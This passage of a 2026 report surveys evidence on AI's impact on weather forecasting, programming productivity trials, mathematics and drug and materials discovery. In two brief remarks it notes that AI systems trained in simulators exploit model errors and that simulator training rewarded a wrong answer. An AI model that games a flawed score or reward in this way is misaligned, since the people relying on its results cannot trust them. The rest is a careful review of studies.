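Weather forecasters have taken learned models further than almost anyone else, and they have decades of measurements to train them on. A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to advance it in small steps. An AI model instead learns from examples how to advance the atmosphere from one recorded state to the next, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. To make a forecast, it applies that step repeatedly to its own output.

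In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a learned model, AIFS, alongside those from its physics-based model, IFS. ECMWF trained the version of AIFS that produces a range of possible forecasts on data for 1979–2022 from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. It then trained that version further on its more recent operational data, up to 2024. The second version of AIFS went live on 12 May 2026, and ECMWF (2026) reports that it also predicts waves and snow cover, both better than the physics model does.

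The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs AIGFS, which it built by further training Google DeepMind's GraphCast model on NOAA's own data (NOAA, 2025). The table compares the systems with the physics models that run beside them.

| AI system | Accuracy against the physics model | Cost of a forecast against the physics model |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's AIFS | Errors 5–15% lower for most variables, better storm tracks, storm intensity too low | For the ensemble version, more than 10 times faster with about 1,000 times less energy |
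| NOAA's AIGFS | Generally better, including storm tracks at longer range, but worse on storm intensity | 0.3% of the computing, about 40 minutes for 16 days |
| NOAA's AIGEFS (31 forecasts at once) | About equal | 9% of the computing |

The European accuracy figures come from ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, and the energy figure comes from ECMWF's announcement of the ensemble version. The American figures come from insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). A NOAA official quoted by CBS News warned that they cover only making a forecast and leave out the resources used for training, although a model that runs several times a day spreads those resources over many forecasts.

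For rain, ECMWF puts the improvement at up to one day, so an AI forecast can be about as good as a physics-based forecast made a day later. The AI system can only forecast weather, and it is probably the strongest example so far of specialised AI improving a whole area of simulation.

The physics models are still needed, though. AIFS gets its starting conditions from a physics-based system that merges the latest observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. It also works on a grid with points 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 for IFS, so it shows less local detail. IFS is also still improving, and in 2025 it made its largest gain in forecast skill in more than a decade.

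The dependence can cause trouble because upgrading the physics model changes the data that the AI model receives. When ECMWF prepared its May 2026 upgrade, the AI forecasts lost accuracy in some places, especially in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that training on data from the new system reduced these losses but did not remove all of them. A car maker that switches to a new mesh or turbulence approximation could have the same problem with a surrogate trained on the old one.

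### Weather outside the training data

Record-breaking weather tests whether a learned model can predict conditions outside its training data. In the first global study, three AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity, and the errors grew as the records became more extreme. The study presented this as evidence that AI weather models cannot extrapolate.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Those models each produced a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39. A model that returns 39 will miss every 42-degree record, even if it has the probabilities exactly right.

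A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that show how likely each outcome is. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

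For record heat three days ahead, Google's WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score (lower is better) 24% below the physics ensemble's, and the other AI system's was 21% below. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of the records were hotter than anything in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16% but lowered its Brier score by only 14%, so the AI systems still did better overall.

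Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year. The AI systems beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every forecast range. Their lead grew as heat records became more extreme, but for wind it shrank with more extreme records and longer forecasts. They also found that the ranking of older, single-forecast models could reverse when they changed the dataset used as the truth. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) also examines how the design of such comparisons affects their results.

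So the early alarm about extrapolation came mostly from a mistake in the testing, at least for temperature. But one year is a short test, and storm intensity is still a weak point. Weather is also unusually easy for a surrogate, because forecasters have more than 40 years of detailed data about a single atmosphere and can check every forecast within days. A record heatwave is only a little more extreme than earlier heatwaves, and the same processes produce it. A new type of car may differ much more from earlier cars, and a car maker may have only a few hundred solver runs and a few dozen wind tunnel measurements to train a surrogate on.

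The source of the training data matters just as much. AI weather models can beat the physics model because they are trained on records corrected with real observations. A drag surrogate trained only on solver output lacks that advantage, so it will mostly give the solver's answers faster unless the company adds its own measurements.

### From simulation to the physical world

Cheaper simulation could help other fields by replacing some physical tests. A car maker that can screen 10,000 shapes on a computer may take three to the wind tunnel instead of ten. How many tests it can skip depends on how large the simulation's error is compared with the differences that matter. If the error is 3% and two rear windows differ by 1%, the simulation alone can't show which is better. The predicted difference may still be reliable if earlier tunnel tests show that the error is almost the same for both.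 The car maker would still need some physical tests, because they provide the evidence that the simulation is accurate enough to replace others.

AI can also practise in simulation. A robot's control program can attempt a movement in a simulator thousands of times faster than a physical robot could, and without breaking anything. A fast surrogate would allow still more attempts, but it would also have more errors for the program to exploit.

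Much of the April 2025 exchange between Cotra and Narayanan is about whether skills learned this way carry over to the real world. Cotra suggested that 10 million rounds of practice in video games might reduce the real examples an AI needs to learn a job from 10 million to 10,000. At one minute per attempt, that would cut real-world practice from 19 years nonstop to one week. If she is right, slow fields would not stay behind for long, and AI's progress across fields could even out suddenly.

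Narayanan, who expects much of the learning to require real use, asked for evidence of a real-world ability developed entirely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also have changed his mind considerably if a personal assistant had arrived within a year or two that could reliably book flights and send emails straight out of the box.

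Robotics already offered partial support for Cotra. In 2023, an autonomous racing drone from the University of Zurich beat three human champions on a real course after learning to fly in a simulator that its builders had made more accurate with data from real flights. This fits quite well with her picture of a lot of simulated practice and a little real data. But household work lacks the fixed course and clear winner of a drone race, and Margondai and colleagues cite a success rate of only 12% for robots at home.

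AI weather models also carry over well to the real world. The models had learned from reconstructed weather, but Wessel and colleagues confirmed their results with readings from weather stations. Real observations had shaped the reconstruction from the start, so this supports Cotra less than it appears to. Both successes depended on correcting the simulated system with measurements of the real one. That takes less time than learning everything in the real world, as Narayanan expects, but it can't begin until the measurements exist.

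Cotra also argued that AI mainly lacks the ability to notice its own mistakes and to learn from few examples, and that once those abilities reach human level, AI may become reliable without years of practice in each job. The physics results fit her point about noticing mistakes well, since GPT-6 Astra usually had the knowledge it needed but failed to catch its own errors. The results don't show that practice in simulation would fix this, because training in a simulator reinforces whatever scores well, and 0.27 scored very well.

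A car maker could run a small version of the experiment Narayanan asked for. It would train an agent only on solver runs, let it pick the next ten body shapes, and have it predict each shape's drag before the wind tunnel test. Accurate predictions for shapes that resemble last year's cars would prove little, so at least half of the ten should be of a kind absent from the training data.

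## What controlled trials show about AI-assisted programming

Engineers write code at nearly every digital step of a simulation, from cleaning up the geometry to plotting the results. Researchers have also tested premise 3 most often in programming, by checking whether people who have AI get more done.

A randomised trial chooses at random who gets AI, or for which tasks, and so avoids the problems with other ways of measuring whether AI speeds up programming. Programmers' own estimates are unreliable because people judge their own speed badly. An hour of writing prompts and reading replies may be less tiring than an hour of writing code, and so seem shorter. Comparing users with non-users can mislead because productive people may be quicker to try new tools. Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it is also unreliable, since programmers give AI the tasks they expect it to handle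 well.

### Sixteen developers in early 2025

The best-known trial, run by METR, is reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It included 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict quality standards and about 1.1 million lines of code each.

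The developers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI for that job. They did 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported the time they spent, including any changes a reviewer asked for. The measure was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

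so a negative S means that AI saved time. The developers expected −24%, and after the study they believed that the figure had been −20%. The measured result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes, and the developers thought it had taken 80. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a 39% saving and machine learning researchers a 38% one.

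The developers could choose whether to use AI on the tasks that allowed it. If they had known exactly when it would help, having that choice wouldn't have slowed them down. The slowdown suggests that they often used AI when it didn't help.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this setting. They also warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same projects. The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date, so the 19% slowdown is of historical interest. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points will probably stay relevant for longer, because it concerns people's judgement.

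### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
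| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the data alone don't rule out that AI made no difference. METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before refused to join, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people who expected the most from AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from joining.

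A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on six of them and by 75% on the other four. AI saves 36% of the time over all ten tasks, but if the developer holds back those four, the measured saving is only 10%. METR thinks that the selection affected a minority of tasks and developers, which limits the error, but in this example a minority of the tasks accounts for most of the time saved.

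Some of the data were poor even for the tasks that developers did submit. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If others also gave up on their slowest tasks, the average time without AI would be too short. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long each task took. If an agent takes an hour to fix a bug while its user writes a different program, counting the full hour toward the bug fix would make AI look slow.

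METR believes, based on conversations with participants, that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is plausible, but some developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't prove it, because developers in the first trial also liked working with AI even though it slowed them down.

### More code in firms

Experiments run long before METR's had found gains. In a laboratory trial, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that at the time mainly suggested the next lines of code. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled a lot of the model's training data.

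Field trials in firms are more realistic. The largest set of these trials covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks than those without it. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports larger gains for less experienced developers, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. This is consistent with METR's first trial, in which all the developers were experienced.

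These trials mostly counted output instead of timing fixed tasks. A common unit is the pull request, a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to review and merge into the main code. AI can raise such counts without raising productivity, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing or by leading people to split one change into several. Results vary even on this measure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reviews field experiments with results ranging from no significant change in merged pull requests to a clear increase.

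Their own, more recent study follows tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company offered them two coding agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. The researchers estimate that engineers who adopted an agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted for the full four months. But the engineers chose whether to adopt, and the busiest were the most likely to try Copilot CLI, so the estimate depends on how well the analysis corrected for such differences. The engineers had also had older versions of Copilot for years, so the 24% is the effect of adding an agent to other AI tools. The effect of using AI compared with using none could be larger.

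Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work further towards a finished product. They used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times, and compared the change in each adopting firm with the change over the same period in firms that had not yet adopted. If output rose from 100 to 130 in the adopters and from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect of AI would be 20. This method works only if the two groups would have changed similarly without AI, an assumption that would be much safer if adoption had been randomised.

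With agents, programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton also counted the work items the firms completed, including an item only after its code was in use. They found a small increase that could have been due to chance, and they could rule out an increase above 12%. The items also had not become bigger, based on a model's predictions of how long each would take an engineer.

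Chen and Stratton trace much of the loss to code review, where reviewers took longer and sent more changes back for revision. This is plausible because METR had reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that recent agents had written for a standard benchmark, even though those fixes had passed the automatic tests.

A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang also found that the gains shrank between writing code and releasing software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but they started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores also received more releases, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A 30% rise in releases is still large, but it probably doesn't provide 30% more value if people don't download the extra apps.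 Downloads also depend, however, on how much time people have for new apps.

### Time saved and value delivered

Some of the confusion comes from work that nobody would have done without AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks". These used to take so long that nobody did them, but people now do many of them because AI makes them quick. The time saved looks enormous, but people's earlier choice to skip these tasks suggests that they weren't worth much.

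Consider an engineer at the car maker with 40 hours a week for programming. Without AI, a meshing script takes 5 hours, so the engineer writes 8 a week. An interactive page for browsing old drag results would take 20 hours, and the engineer never makes one. With AI, a script takes 4 hours and a page takes 1, and the engineer now produces 9 scripts and 4 pages a week. There are at least three ways to measure the gain:

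- The old week's work would now take 32 hours instead of 40, a gain of 1.25 times.
- The new week's work would have taken 125 hours without AI, a gain of about 3.1 times.
- If a page is worth half as much as a script, the value of a week's work has risen from 8 scripts to the equivalent of 11, or about 1.4 times.

Cunningham and Whitfill prove that, under certain conditions, these measures always come in the same order:

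uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The proof assumes that people spend their time where it is worth most, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The first assumption is doubtful because METR's developers used AI even when it slowed them down. Still, the inequality explains how an engineer can honestly report being three times as fast while the employer sees much less benefit.

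METR (2026) found the same effect among its own staff. It used a language model to estimate how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, produced by seven technical staff in January, would have taken by hand. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had spent. METR treats these as rough upper limits on the real gain. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, there were between three and four that the person would not have done without AI, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code, so someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is at most 2.5 times as productive overall.

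The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's trials randomised one task at a time, so they may have missed some of the benefit of running agents in parallel.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but put the increase in value at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could find public work from only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the increase. The distinction between speed and value matters inside AI companies too. Anthropic reported eight times as much merged code, which METR (2026) took to imply a gain of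 more than twofold for its researchers, not eightfold.

Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 markers of productivity across the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used about five. With so many measures, it is easy to find a result that supports almost any view. Wittig and Mailach conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

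### People who program for another job

Simulation engineers are mainly specialists in a physical field who write code to work in it, so evidence about scientists who program may be more relevant to them than evidence about Microsoft's software developers.

The closest trial is in social science. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. The study also found that researchers who had chosen to adopt agents on their own produced more research than those who had not. Without a randomised trial, that difference could have been mistaken for a large effect of AI.

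Neither result is conclusive. Six months is a short time to produce a social science paper, so some of the extra projects may still become papers. Or the researchers may never finish them, which would make them the academic version of Cadillac tasks. The control group also used AI. For data cleaning, for example, 34% of those with access used it, against 25% of the others. The effect of using an agent was therefore probably larger than the 14% effect of being offered one.

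Knowing the subject seems to help people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% of sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% for users at an intermediate level or above. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

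That is encouraging for an aerodynamicist with mediocre Python skills. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a successful session may have made the user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone later used the code.

### Comparing one model with another

As people become less willing to work without AI, trials can compare two models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

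Because the task is fixed, nobody can hold back the jobs that suit AI best or fill the time with Cadillac tasks. But the result covers only one task, and a favourable one, since a computer can time a program objectively. It also measures the gain over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as they would be without AI. If Opus 4.6 made no difference, the figure would be 1.8.

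Two models, both from 2026, differed by a factor of 1.8, so every older figure here may be out of date. Anthropic's social science trial began in March, and its results appeared in December. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they grew more than fivefold in between. The Microsoft data end in April, and Chen and Stratton's data end in March. None of these studies compared work using Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra with work done without AI.

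Today's agents very probably save programmers a good deal of time on many tasks, and more than the 18% METR estimated. There is only weak evidence that they raise finished output by nearly as much, and the best study of firms suggests that the agents of early 2026 did not. Better models could change that by writing code that reviewers accept the first time. They will do less to fix how poorly people judge their own speed, so a car maker that wants to know whether its engineers are getting more done should count validated designs.

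## AI in mathematics and in the experimental sciences

It was hard to tell from the programming trials whether doing tasks faster led to more finished work. This is easier to judge in mathematics, because a theorem is a finished product and mathematicians have kept lists of open problems for more than a century.

### Counting solved problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the earlier record for a single year was four. At an annual rate of 64, mathematics was settling its best-known problems 16 times as fast as in its best previous year.

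The count has two weaknesses. Mentions in papers measure how famous a problem is, and AI companies aim at famous problems because solving one makes news. The 32 therefore probably received much more effort than ordinary problems would, so the count doesn't measure how much faster ordinary problems are being solved. The list is also running out. Another six months at the same pace would leave 36 problems, and six months after that only four. The rate will have to drop soon even if AI keeps improving, so finding out whether the rise lasts will require a longer list.

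Longer lists of open problems exist, but the records of when each problem was solved are incomplete. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of the solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a survey from August, concluded that mathematical discovery had sped up "somewhat". Its clearest figure was the number of new combinatorics papers, which rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, though not every paper reports a discovery.

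Two months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released the largest batch of results, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results four days after the release. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of the computing that ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

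The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on 9% of them. Companies rarely publish such a rate. Terence Tao pointed out in a lecture that summer that they announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human help. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, avoids these omissions by giving every model the same 68 open Erdős problems and $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the four other models solved none. But Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, and only a Lean proof counted.

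Models do much better on some other sets. Johnson's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* describes a test called First Proof, in which 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' work. Between them, the systems passed on seven of the ten problems. So AI's success rate depends heavily on who chooses the problems. A low rate also matters less than it seems to, because a failed attempt uses few resources. A mathematician who failed at 91% of 4,000 open problems would still have solved 360 of them, and would be the most productive in history.

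Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that a fifth of AI's results were counterexamples (single cases that break a general claim), compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the past decade. In OpenAI's October batch the share was 21%. These figures are evidence against the common suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer might find by trying a great many cases.

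### What the AI contributed in three cases

A 1946 conjecture by Erdős limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, all between neighbouring points. Shrinking the grid so that a chess knight's move has length one gives 288. Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions, so the number of unit pairs per point can rise, but extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. He expected the number of unit pairs per point to grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n to the power 0.01.

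In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* places the result among a run of decades-old problems that AI has solved by itself. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs per point grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n. The points of a square grid correspond to a simple number system, and the model built its arrangements from more complicated related systems from algebraic number theory. The model supplied the central idea, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

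The second case is the work needed to multiply two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Many programs, including solvers, multiply matrices constantly. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. Exponents lower than 3 are possible, and *Q* lists the records since 1969.

| Method | Exponent | Extra work when n doubles |
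|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| 1969 | 2.8074 | 7 times |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 times |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.17 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.76 times |

Six improvements after 2010 lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, by 0.0024 in total. OpenAI's AI-generated method lowered it by 0.12, about 50 times as much. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. That value rules out the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, which would mean that multiplying two matrices could take hardly longer than writing out their entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

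Lowering the exponent in October took only one better method, but to prove in November that 9/4 is the limit, the AI had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, which trial and error cannot do. Here, too, people explained and checked the results afterwards. Three weeks after the October release, the computer scientist Amir Shpilka published an explanation of it, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). For the November result, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4* (2026) describes rebuilding the Lean proof from its 592 modules and running it through two separate checking programs.

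In the third case, the researchers described who did what. Suppose a power company knows the price of every possible cable between villages and wants the cheapest set that connects them all. Computer scientists call the answer a minimum spanning tree. An algorithm has to check every possible cable at least once, so the best possible running time is linear, meaning proportional to the number of cables. An algorithm from the 1990s achieved this using random choices, but nobody had found one that did it without them.

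On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that does. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. This editorial work is a large part of what makes a result useful to other people.

None of the three results is likely to speed up an engineer's computations soon. The best earlier spanning tree algorithm without random choices already ran in so close to linear time that the difference would hardly show on any real network. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One of those results is a faster Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting a signal into frequencies. It lowers the power of a logarithm in the running time from 1 to what Aaronson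 writes as 0.9999999999999. Even for a signal with a billion values, that change alone would save less than a trillionth of the work.

AI has also answered one of the most famous questions in mathematics, about the Navier–Stokes equations, but the answer doesn't change the drag figures engineers use. These equations describe the motion of fluids, and solvers approximate them to find a car's drag. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that about ten thousand AI agents took 88 hours in September to prove that the equations can break down in finite time if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

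### Whether solved problems are the right thing to count

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until it could go into a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers, announced in a rush and without proper credit to earlier work, will damage that process.

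A serious objection to any claim that mathematics has accelerated is that, with AI, the number of solved problems can grow without a matching growth in understanding. The number was a fair measure of new understanding while people did the solving, since a person can hardly prove a famous conjecture without understanding the proof. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the announcement was four pages long and the formal proof 17 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 197 days.

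However, there is evidence that these proofs give specialists more than a true-or-false answer. Shpilka wrote his explanation of the new matrix method in only three weeks. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' comments on the October results. One of them, Roman Sauer, recognised a favourite trick of his own within two days, in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

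Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says the standard for understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He says that interpreting an AI's proof may also take many mathematicians, and that this need not be a flaw. Aaronson is closer to the medallists on this point. He expects practical uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, and sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

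Whether mathematics has sped up depends partly on what counts as its output. The number of settled questions has risen sixteenfold, and it is hard to see how a flaw in the count could explain a rise that large. The rise in ideas that mathematicians can teach and build on is probably much smaller, but nobody has measured it. A reasonable first step would be to count how many of the 32 solutions have been explained by somebody who had no part in finding them, and how long each explanation took to appear.

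The objection is weaker in engineering. A car maker wants to know a car's drag and would usually accept a correct number that nobody could explain, provided wind tunnel tests confirmed it.

### Ideas, compounds and materials

On a Sunday afternoon in July 2026, Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. Experimental scientists can rarely check a result that quickly because they have to make the substance, grow the cells or recruit the patients. It is therefore important to distinguish between what AI has proposed, what experiments have confirmed, and what regulators have approved.

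Language models can produce many research proposals. In the idea-counting test by Mathur and colleagues, the best model averaged about 35 ideas for each request, such as "Propose an experiment to detect a new fundamental force of nature". Another language model judged each idea, and the round ended when one scored below 15 out of 100 for coherence or was too similar to an earlier one. Nobody carried out any of the experiments, so the score measures how long a model can keep producing distinct and passable ideas, which is useful for brainstorming but very far from a discovery.

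*A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) describes using AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds and predict which would kill bacteria. The researchers made 24 of them, and seven worked in the laboratory, a very good rate for new antibiotics. Two reduced infections in mice, one against gonorrhoea and the other against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. But the difficulty of making the compounds also limited how many could be tested. Chemists could make only two of about 80 promising designs against gonorrhoea.

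In materials science, even a successful experiment can leave it unclear whether anything is new. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) presented MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes crystals with requested properties. The team asked it for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and made one of its suggestions, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. The measured value was 169 gigapascals, 15.5% too low but close for a first attempt. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2025), the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that chemists had described the same compound in 1972 and that it was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, the experiment confirmed the prediction, but the material was not a new discovery.

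An often-cited 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and materials discovery is not reliable evidence. In May 2025, MIT, where he had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings and asked for its withdrawal.

Some experiments are fast, though. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients, and GPT-5 used the results of each round to plan the next. The cost of making the test protein fell by 40%. The work suits AI for the same reason software does, because a machine can run and score thousands of attempts without waiting for an animal to recover or a patient to come back. The result covers only one protein, and a cheaper recipe is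 a more modest goal than a new medicine. Still, it suggests that the parts of experimental science robots can handle may speed up long before the rest.

### Medicines

The AI-designed drug with the best published evidence is probably rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the protein to target and designed the molecule, and the company had a candidate ready for safety testing in about 18 months. Reaching that point often takes several years.

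*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial that followed, in which 71 patients were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in the placebo group. This is promising because patients with the disease normally get worse. But each group had only 17 or 18 people, the trial was mainly meant to check safety, and the uncertainty ranges for the highest-dose and placebo groups overlap, so a larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit or none.

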